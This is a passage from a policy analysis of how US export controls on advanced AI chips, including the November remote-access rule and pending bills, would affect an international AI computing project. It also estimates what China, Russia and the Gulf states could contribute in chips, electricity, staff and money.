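A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the US government sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule also restored older licence requirements for arms-embargoed countries and two other groups, which include the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

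BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still amend the rule. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how to add up linked sites. The threshold is hard to apply to shared machines because TPP measures speed rather than the amount of work done. A Chinese laboratory that used a 100,000-chip cluster for one hour a week would be far above the threshold during that hour, but its average over the week, about 600 chips, would be below it.

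### The bills in Congress

A chip that stays in the United States is not exported, so the November rule seems not to cover American data centres. A Chinese laboratory could therefore find it easier to use a cluster in Texas than one in Finland, although sanctions and other US rules might still block it from doing so.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would let BIS close this gap. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) says the act would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expected much closer scrutiny of cloud companies' foreign customers as a result. The bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature, and it does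 not appear to have become law by early December. BIS based its November rule on a 2018 act and its existing power over chip shipments, which also suggests that it did not yet have the new power.

The Chip Security Act, first introduced in 2025, does not appear to be law. It would require makers to build location checks into advanced chips for export and to report chips found in the wrong place. If it passed, a project that moved donated accelerators between members' sites would have to tell the exporter first or risk a report to BIS.

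### A project of allies

Suppose Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom set up a project with one campus in France, and Japan ships it 10,000 B200s. Japan needs no licence, because France is not on any of the lists, none of the members is in the arms-embargoed group, and no Chinese company uses the machines.

The Diffusion Rule would have required licences worldwide, with an exception for 18 allies and partners, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Five of the seven states that launched the European Future AI Initiative were among the 18, but Luxembourg and Poland were not, so they would have received American chips on worse terms than the other five. BIS never enforced the rule and has now formally withdrawn it.

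Even a project made up of allies must find out who ultimately owns each customer if it rents out spare capacity. Nexperia, for example, would probably count as a Chinese customer despite its Dutch headquarters, because the Chinese company Wingtech still formally owns it. The project could cap such customers at a total of 700 H100s and would lose little business by doing so.

It's less clear how the rules apply if Chinese companies don't use the machines directly but pay to query the project's finished model. The project's chips would then be running the model for them. BIS wrote that it was concerned about running advanced models as well as training them, so a cautious project would count those chips towards the threshold.

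### A Geneva organisation with China as a member

Suppose a dozen states, including China, set up a treaty organisation in Geneva. It has 100,000 H100s in France, and China holds a fifth of the votes.

If BIS decided that the organisation itself was Chinese, it would presume refusal for every chip. That reading would be strained, because the organisation is headquartered in Switzerland, has no parent company, and has eleven other members who can outvote China.

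The users of the data centre are a more likely problem. If the organisation gave Chinese universities or companies their own time on the cluster, it would need a licence once they could use 758 chips. It could avoid this by letting only its own staff use the machines and giving every member the finished model. Whether that would be enough depends on two pieces of wording in the November rule.

The rule covers computing provided "to or for" a restricted entity, directly or indirectly, and a training run whose results go to twelve governments is arguably for all twelve. If BIS attributed a fifth of the cluster to China because of its votes, China's part would be 20,000 chips, or 317 million TPP, which is 26 times the threshold. To stay under the threshold on this reading, China would have to hold less than 0.8% of the votes, which would make membership worth very little.

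The other question is what counts as a restricted entity. BIS's summary of the rule mentions "companies", while its fuller description covers "an entity" that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in the listed places. In January, BIS used "company or other entity" to describe who may not control a testing laboratory, so it can use broader wording when it wants to. The organisation's lawyers could argue that the Chinese government is not a company and that governments don't have headquarters in the ordinary sense. BIS's lawyers could reply that "entity" is broad enough to include a ministry or a state laboratory, and that the general definitions in US export law count both foreign governments and international organisations as foreign persons. There is no public ruling on this, probably because no such organisation has tried to buy chips.

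Nvidia would almost certainly ask BIS for a licence or a written opinion before shipping anything, because it would not want to be the test case. The treaty would be public, so Nvidia couldn't claim not to know that China was a member. The organisation's immunities in Switzerland and France would not help, because BIS would be regulating the seller.

The founders could also leave China out at first and admit it in year three, after the machines were running. But this would be a change of use, so the project might need a licence to keep using chips it had received legally. Each chip donor would have a reason to oppose China's entry, because it would put the donor's gift at risk.

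A trained model may be easier to share with China than the chips that trained it. In November BIS removed the export category that the Diffusion Rule had created for the weights of advanced models. Other controls could still apply to a model with obvious military uses.

### A site in Malaysia

In the last case, Malaysia's government offers the allies a finished site with land, a building and a grid connection. It can give these freely because the rules cover chips and related technology. But Japan would need a licence to send its 10,000 accelerators to Malaysia, even if every user were Japanese or French.

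An American cloud company could install the same chips nearby without a licence, provided the exporter filed the required reports. The project could use this exemption by letting an American company own and run the hardware. It would then depend on one more American company, the sort of arrangement that the partnership proposed in the *Blueprint* by Abecassis and colleagues is meant to avoid.

If the Malaysian government already owns suitable chips, the form of the gift affects whether it needs a licence. Transferring the chips to the project within Malaysia would need one because the chips would have a new user. Shipping them to France probably wouldn't need one, because France isn't a restricted destination. A capacity share would probably be possible too. Malaysia would still own and operate the machines while the project's engineers used them over the internet, and Wiley's lawyers think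 BIS's old view of remote computing still applies in a narrower form. A very long or exclusive capacity share might still look like a change of user.

Malaysia might still be subject to the rule if it designed its own chips. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted unless the designer can prove otherwise, and the November rule gave designers in the countries that need licences fewer ways to prove this.

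| Gift | Allies, site in France | Geneva organisation with China | Allies, site in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accelerators | No licence | Licence probably needed | Licence needed, unless the user is American |
| Capacity share on chips already in place | No licence | Licence if Chinese use exceeds the threshold | Probably no licence |
| Land, building and power | No licence | No licence | No licence |

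### Exemptions for joint projects

US export law has a standing exception for government and intergovernmental work. It covers, among other things, equipment for international nuclear inspectors, some supplies for NATO and certain parts that the International Space Station needs at short notice. But BIS allows only a few exceptions for advanced AI chips. These have included the provision for shipments for US government agencies, but not those for inspectors, NATO or the space station. If the United States joined the project, one of its agencies might be able to equip a site that it ran itself, but the other members couldn't use the same provision.

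The treaties behind the older projects don't override export controls. The space station agreement requires partners to exchange the goods and technical data the work needs, but only as far as their own laws allow. The ITER agreement, whose members include China and Russia, contains a similar reservation. A state that has promised a part to either project can therefore lawfully refuse to send it if its export laws forbid the transfer.

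Lawmakers have instead written narrow exemptions for these projects. A US law of 2000 restricted American payments to Russia for the space station, as part of an effort to stop Russia from helping Iran's weapons programmes. NASA later needed Russian spacecraft to carry its astronauts, so in 2005 Congress made a temporary exemption, which it extended several times. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS adopted a policy of refusing most exports to Russia but continued to review exports for space cooperation between governments case by case. The European Union's sanctions let national authorities permit some exports for civil nuclear research. Russia still shipped a large magnet to ITER in November 2022.

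Congress made the 2005 exemption when the United States needed the Russian spacecraft. An AI project that included the United States might obtain a similar exemption for its sites, but one without the United States would have much less to offer in return.

Sanctions can also stop a member from paying in cash. Iran, a member of the SESAME research X-ray source in Jordan, has struggled for years to pay its dues because sanctions keep its banks out of the international payment system. No general exemption for scientific cooperation solved the problem.

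The abandoned Diffusion Rule contains the closest thing to a model for AI chips. It would have let a trusted company from the United States or certain allied countries apply for a single authorisation to build data centres in many places, instead of a licence for each shipment. BIS could offer an international project the same treatment, but the project would probably have to accept American conditions on security and on who could use its machines.

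### Protection for the project

An alliance of states would need many of these controls even if BIS did not require them. Members that give accelerators worth hundreds of millions of dollars will want assurance that nobody can resell them to a rival or secretly rent them out. A treaty can forbid this, but the project would have no police and few ways to punish a government. BIS can fine companies and cut off supplies, and sellers already have to investigate their customers.

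There is some evidence that the danger is real. Johnson mentions reports that Nvidia made $12 billion of deals with Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule. He argued in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited gaps in the controls for years and that closing them would protect America's lead in AI.

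Keeping that lead is an American interest that other members may not share. The controls protect those members as long as they and the United States want to exclude the same countries. The rules also do little about a host that seizes machines already in its territory. BIS could punish the host by refusing it new chips, but this would not recover the seized machines.

### A veto over other members' gifts

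The same powers let the US government decide what other states may give each other. It could refuse a licence for Japan's gift to Malaysia even if the United States contributed nothing to the project and every member had approved the gift. It could also in effect decide who joins, by refusing licences for a project that has China as a member.

It can also change the rules faster than a group of states could amend a treaty. Since October 2022, BIS has issued at least five major rules on AI chips, one of which it never enforced. The November rule took effect three days after BIS released it, and BIS invited comments only afterwards. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes officials in Singapore working out what the rule meant for them and warns that it could end the region's boom in data centres. Singapore's chips now need licences even though its government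 had not condoned evasion. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that Singapore does not tolerate companies using their links with the country to get around other countries' laws.

It isn't always clear who in Washington a member would have to persuade. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. A project that had spent years building trust with BIS's licensing officers might find that somebody else makes the decision.

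In the rule, the Commerce Department threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls. A member could therefore risk its ordinary trade with America by hosting a cluster that the US government disliked.

The veto is limited because BIS can't switch off machines already running, and a project of allies that keeps Chinese use below the threshold needs no licence today. But chips lose value so quickly that a ban on new ones would hurt a project within a couple of years. Europe, Japan and Canada have no accelerator makers that could replace Nvidia and AMD at this scale, and the chips they design usually depend on factories with American equipment. American consent is therefore close to a requirement for a project that wants to train leading models, even if the United States isn't a member.

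The founders could reduce the risk by asking the US government, before anyone buys chips, for a multi-year authorisation that names the sites and members and for a written opinion on how BIS would count shared use. A later administration could still withdraw the authorisation, so the project could also ask for enough notice to at least finish a training run.

The members also have to agree on who bears the loss when a licence is late. If $300 million of accelerators wait six months in a warehouse while prices fall at 30% a year, they lose about $49 million in value. The donor should probably bear that loss if it chose chips or a supplier that needed a licence. If the licence is needed only because the other members admitted China or picked a site in Malaysia, it would be fairer for them to share the loss and credit the donor with the chips' value on the day they were ready to ship.

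## What China and other restricted states could contribute

China has more AI computing power than any country except the United States, but much of it isn't China's to contribute. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated in spring 2026 that Chinese users had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Main obstacle to giving it away |
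|---|---|---|
| Rented from data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | Somebody else owns the chips |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | Chinese companies want them all, and the US warns against using them |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | Moving them or changing their user needs a US licence |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | They broke US law on the way in |

The last three rows add up to the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s inside China. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that puts the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If the government counted 16-bit operations, that equals 1.6 million H100s, so the two figures roughly agree.

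### Huawei's chips

Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of the computing power in the Chinese-made row. Its current chip is the Ascend 950, and the version with faster memory is the 950DT. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, a September 2026 report, Epoch AI calculates that the 950DT does about half as many operations a second as an H100, which Nvidia has sold since 2022. Nvidia's newer B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT on numbers stored in very few bits, but has only twice the memory bandwidth.

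The credited value of a donated Ascend chip would depend heavily on the benchmark. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. If the project credited China with what the same number of operations would cost on a B300, each 950DT would count for about $5,900. If it used memory bandwidth instead, each would count for the full $20,000.

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million. One reason for the gap is that US and allied controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits only about half as many transistors into the same area.

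The tighter limit is currently high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 of this year's Ascends use foreign HBM from stockpiles or earlier smuggling, and another 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM, while 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese factories can already supply. Without foreign memory, this year's output would have been equivalent to about 500,000 H100s instead of 880,000. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

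Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. It plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 Ascend chips this year, but hasn't published figures showing how fast distant chips in the same system can exchange data. A project would need to test one of these systems before training on it.

Software used to be a serious weakness of Huawei's Ascend chips. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on them but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier, and DeepSeek now does this on Ascends for large numbers of users. It published the code it uses on 1 December 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

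*DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives DeepSeek's figures for its V4.1 Flash model on the 950DT. A typical user waits 0.28 seconds for the first word and then gets 138 tokens a second. DeepSeek puts revenue at 117.9 yuan (about $17.50) per chip-hour, more than five times the hourly rent of an H100. However, the revenue figure seems to be for a fully busy chip, and DeepSeek had already processed 97% of the input text it charged users for.

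Outsiders disagree about how good Huawei's software has become. Epoch AI thinks it is years behind Nvidia's. Shan and Patel (*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, 2026) say it is already mature, and they expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei chips by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek's figures support Shan and Patel on running models, but the figures are not evidence that a project could train a leading model on Huawei's Ascend chips.

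### The American warning against using them

Since May 2025, anyone who accepts an Ascend chip has also had to consider US law. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as chips that Huawei probably developed or produced in violation of US export rules. General Prohibition 10 forbids buying, using, lending, financing or transporting an item with knowledge that such a violation has occurred.

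BIS reasons that Chinese chips this powerful probably depend on American design software or on factory equipment derived from American technology. The designer would then have needed a licence to send its plans to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send back the finished chips. BIS presumes that neither had one. It tells anyone who wants to use the chips to check with the supplier first, and allows an exception only for taking individual chips apart or testing them to see what they can do.

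The warning covers foreigners as well as Americans, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). According to Timewell, which sells export-compliance software, BIS's first announcement referred to using Ascends "anywhere in the world", and BIS later withdrew those words. But the guidance itself is still addressed to companies "in the United States and abroad".

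BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the guidance or penalised anyone merely for using an Ascend chip. The guidance doesn't name the Ascend 950, but BIS says its list of chips isn't exhaustive. The 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, well above the 4,800 at which US rules cover data-centre chips.

Because the prohibition covers use, leaving the Ascends in China might not reduce the legal risk. A project could run the same risk by having engineers in Geneva log in to them as by shipping them to France. The likely penalty for an international body would be losing its supply of American chips, which would hurt the project far more than the Ascends would help it.

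China's commerce ministry replied in May 2025 that anyone who helped to enforce the guidance might be breaking Chinese law. A European company that ran the project's data centre could therefore risk American penalties for accepting the chips, or Chinese penalties for citing the American guidance when refusing them. Malaysia ran into this problem the same month, when a deputy minister announced a national AI system with 3,000 Ascends and her office retracted the remarks about Huawei a day later.

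### Nvidia chips in China and abroad

Chinese companies legally own many Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia weakened to satisfy US rules, along with about 198,000 A100s and 237,000 chips of two other types made for China. An H20 has only 15% of an H100's computing power, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained AI models.

China couldn't ship these chips to the project, or transfer them to a new user in China, without an American licence. It could probably leave them with their owners and let the project use them remotely. Remote use would suit the H20s, which could run models for users and generate training data. Many of the A100s are more than four years old, so they would add little.

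The project would need to know where each chip came from. *Geopolitics of AI* reports Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's estimate. If smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, a share of capacity in an ordinary Chinese cluster could easily include some. Nvidia won't service smuggled chips, and General Prohibition 10 applies to them too.

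The computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad is the largest source and the hardest to pass on. Firms can't normally give away machines they rent, and under the November rule the operator may need a US licence to keep serving a large Chinese tenant. Some of these tenants have built or filled whole sites in Southeast Asia. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, BIS guidance from May 2026 let genuine data-centre operators keep using, "until further notice", chips they should have had a licence for. That permission doesn't clearly extend to lending the chips or giving them away.

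A Chinese company could instead end its lease early so that the project could sign a new one. Washington might welcome the change if the project had no Chinese users. But China would be giving up only its place in the queue, and the project would still have to pay the rent unless China also sent cash.

Engineers in Beijing can train a model on a single large rented site in Malaysia. ChinaTalk thinks signal delay keeps Chinese firms from doing much large-scale training on rented machines, which may be true when the machines are split among many small clusters in different countries. I would treat the rented capacity as useful to China now but unreliable as a contribution to the project. American policy on it also depends on relations with China. President Trump suggested in November that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, an operator of such capacity, to avoid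 a "blow up" with Beijing, ABC News reports.

### A share of Horinger

The simplest large contribution would be a share of a data centre that already runs on Chinese chips. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the biggest. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units on each building and worked out how much power the equipment inside could draw. They then estimated which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened.

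They estimate roughly 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equal to 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000). The central figure is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye searched for other large Chinese sites and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reports that the Envision Group has finished what the company calls the world's largest "single-unit" AI computing facility, but "single-unit" could mean many things.

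Horinger would still be a useful gift. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If Horinger's chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, the whole campus could do that many operations in six months. A fifth of the campus would take two and a half years, and the model would be long out of date by then.

Huawei's Horinger campus will probably grow slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, after Huawei opens a building for Ascend 950s.

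Other members would worry about what happens to the model, because China would have the same powers over the machines as any host, and Chinese law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. A project that feared losing its weights could use Horinger only for models it meant to publish anyway, or to generate training data with an older model. Members that regard China as a rival would probably reject even these uses.

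### Electricity, staff and money

China's most obvious surplus is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026), a *Straits Times* article, describes how a boom in generation could help China narrow the gap in AI. China also has plenty of data-centre buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds, compared with 56 in the United States.

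China could contribute a site with power without an American licence, but installing American chips there would require one. A project that accepted a site in China would therefore have to fill it with Ascends, which need much more electricity. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts of equipment power for each H100-equivalent, while the 400,000 Nvidia accelerators in the CFG plan would use less than a quarter of that per H100-equivalent. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about 12 cents an hour for each H100-equivalent, which is small next to an H100 rent of around $3 an hour. Cheap Chinese electricity therefore wouldn't save the project much money. The main advantage of a site in China is that it could open without waiting years for a grid connection.

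China could easily send staff, who are scarcer than buildings. It has many engineers who can get good results from weak chips, as DeepSeek's work on Ascend chips shows. But seconded researchers would learn the project's methods and could take them home, so members that wouldn't trust China with the weights would probably keep its researchers away from the most sensitive work. American law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country.

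Other members would find money the easiest contribution to accept. One-twelfth of the CFG budget is about 2.6 billion euros, which China could easily afford. If the project could buy Nvidia chips, China would also get more computing power for its money than by donating Ascend chips. Matching 90,000 H100s would take about 180,000 Ascend 950s, which would cost $3.6 billion at Epoch AI's assumed price. Nvidia chips with the same computing power would cost about 1.2 billion euros at CFG prices.

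Accepting cash from China would make China a member of the project, and Nvidia might then need a licence to sell chips to the project, whoever paid for them.

### What Beijing allows and offers

The Chinese government itself limits the supply of American chips. In 2025 it advised companies to avoid two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, according to GuruFocus' *China's AI Gambit*. It also reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. ChinaTalk's count excludes orders for the faster H200 because they were held up by US and Chinese approval processes at the time.

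By discouraging purchases of American chips, Beijing sustains demand for Huawei's chips but leaves itself fewer to donate to an international project. An H200 does the work of about two Ascend 950s, so each one that a Chinese company bought would free about two Huawei chips for China to give away.

Huawei had hoped to sell its Ascend chips abroad. In September 2026 it shelved the plan because it couldn't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). The government could still order Huawei to set some chips aside for diplomatic purposes, but a Chinese AI company would then have to wait longer for its chips.

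Chinese law can also restrict contributions. The Export Control Law of 2020 lets the government require licences for goods and technology on national-security grounds, so a shipment of Ascend chips could need permission from Beijing as well as Washington. The data rules are relatively relaxed. Since March 2024, personal data that a company collects abroad, processes in China and sends back out has been exempt from the usual checks, unless Chinese personal data or data the government classes as important is added. A project could therefore train a model on foreign text at Horinger and take it out of China, but a model trained partly on sensitive Chinese data might have to remain there.

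Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, probably to be based in Shanghai, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit that autumn. An action plan that China published alongside the proposal calls for more computing infrastructure and for helping developing countries use AI. China does not appear to have published a promise of a specific number of chips or computing hours. Until it does, the project should treat the proposal as a sign that China might be willing to contribute, but should not record a contribution.

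### How much China could spare

Chinese-made chips are the best starting point, because Beijing can direct them without breaking an American licence. Adding Huawei's 2026 output to ChinaTalk's figure of 904,000 gives a stock of about 1.78 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year. This is somewhat too high, since ChinaTalk's figure may already include a few chips made early in the year, and many of the latest chips are not yet installed. The total also leaves out new chips from Huawei's Chinese competitors, which would raise it.

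| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made stock, H100-equivalents | 1.78 million | 1.78 million | 1.78 million |
| Legally bought foreign chips, used in place | None | None | 0.46 million |
| Share that Beijing redirects | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Possible contribution | 36,000 | 89,000 | 224,000 |
| Equivalent in Huawei's 2026 output | 2 weeks | 5 weeks | 13 weeks |

The percentages are guesses. No Ascend chips are idle, so the amount China can spare depends on how long the government will make its own companies wait for chips. A five-week delay seems politically possible for a project China cared about, but thirteen weeks would be hard to justify to DeepSeek or Alibaba.

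The central figure is about one Horinger. That would be roughly 9% of the computing power in the CFG plan, close to an equal share for one of a dozen members. At its rated speed, it would also exceed the 79,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI found in the six G7 countries other than the United States in its incomplete count of October 2025. If weaker software and networks reduced the rated speed by a third, the project would get the equivalent of about 60,000 H100s.

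The dozen states in the Geneva example would have to weigh this against the risk of admitting China. They have 100,000 H100s, and if BIS objected to China's membership, they could lose access to the next generation of American chips. Nvidia produces about 26 times as much computing power a year as Huawei, so a project that had to choose between them on technical grounds would choose Nvidia. China's hardware makes more sense for a project that has already lost access to American chips or never had it.

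### Do the controls keep China's share small?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that US export controls limit China's computing power and that Washington should keep them. It calculates that selling China three million H200s in one year would give the country more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029, and would let it build data centres around the world that compete with American ones. The Institute for Progress adds that refusing to sell doesn't create a market for Huawei, because Beijing would protect Huawei's sales at home anyway and Huawei can't make enough chips to supply other countries.

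The gap between Huawei and Nvidia is very large, but the Council overstates it by claiming that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. A hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Epoch AI projects for Nvidia in 2028.

Critics reply that Chinese firms have learned from scarcity to do without American suppliers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes how these firms changed the way they serve models to suit weaker hardware. It also notes that DeepSeek still ran most of its work on Western chips at the time, and that using Huawei chips had delayed its next model. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that Chinese chips and freely downloadable Chinese models could eventually put China at the centre of the world's AI ecosystem.

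The two sides disagree partly because they are talking about different years. For 2026 and 2027, the evidence favours the supporters of controls. Huawei cancelled its foreign sales for lack of chips, as they predicted, and its stock of foreign memory is running out. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would still make just 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory makers, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. A tenth of that would equip a project larger than the CFG plan, and China would need no American licence to ship it. Recipients would still risk violating General Prohibition 10, but BIS might find it much harder to enforce against dozens of governments than against a few companies.

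Whether China would have chips left over in 2030 depends mostly on its own demand, which neither side can forecast well. The leading clusters will also have grown by then, so a contribution that looks enormous today might make up only a modest share of one. I think export controls make China a minor donor for the next few years, but also strengthen its reasons to build a chip supply that Washington can't block.

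### Russia

Russia has very little computing power to offer. The technology company Yandex built Chervonenkis in 2021, and it was for some time the fastest machine in the country. Its 1,592 A100s are equal to about 500 H100s, or 0.6% of Horinger. Russian companies have certainly obtained more chips since, partly through intermediaries, but American and European sanctions forbid most such sales, so Russia could hardly list those chips in a contribution agreement.

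Russia could offer cheap electricity, a cold climate and good mathematicians. A data centre there would have to run on Chinese chips, which China doesn't have to spare. Sanctions on Russian banks would also make it difficult for Russia to contribute cash. Russia has kept delivering parts to ITER during the war in Ukraine, but it had joined long before the war and the other members needed its components. An AI project would have no similar reason to admit Russia, and most European governments would refuse.

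### The Gulf states

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can get leading American chips, but only under conditions set by the US government. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, subject to strict security and reporting requirements. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, each company's allowance comes to 87,500 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Horinger and with far better software.

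Under those requirements, a Gulf state couldn't ship the chips to another restricted country without permission. Giving the project a large share of the capacity might also count as a change of user, which G42 or Humain would have to clear with the US government first. The United States would be more likely to agree if it were a member of the project. A partnership of middle powers that wanted to depend less on America would gain little from a cluster that American officials monitor.

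The Gulf states also have sovereign wealth funds worth trillions of dollars, and a project of allies could spend Gulf money on chips for a campus in France without needing a licence. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could disrupt Gulf investment in AI, so this money may be less dependable than it looks. The war is also a reason not to put the project's only cluster in the Gulf, even if power there is cheap.
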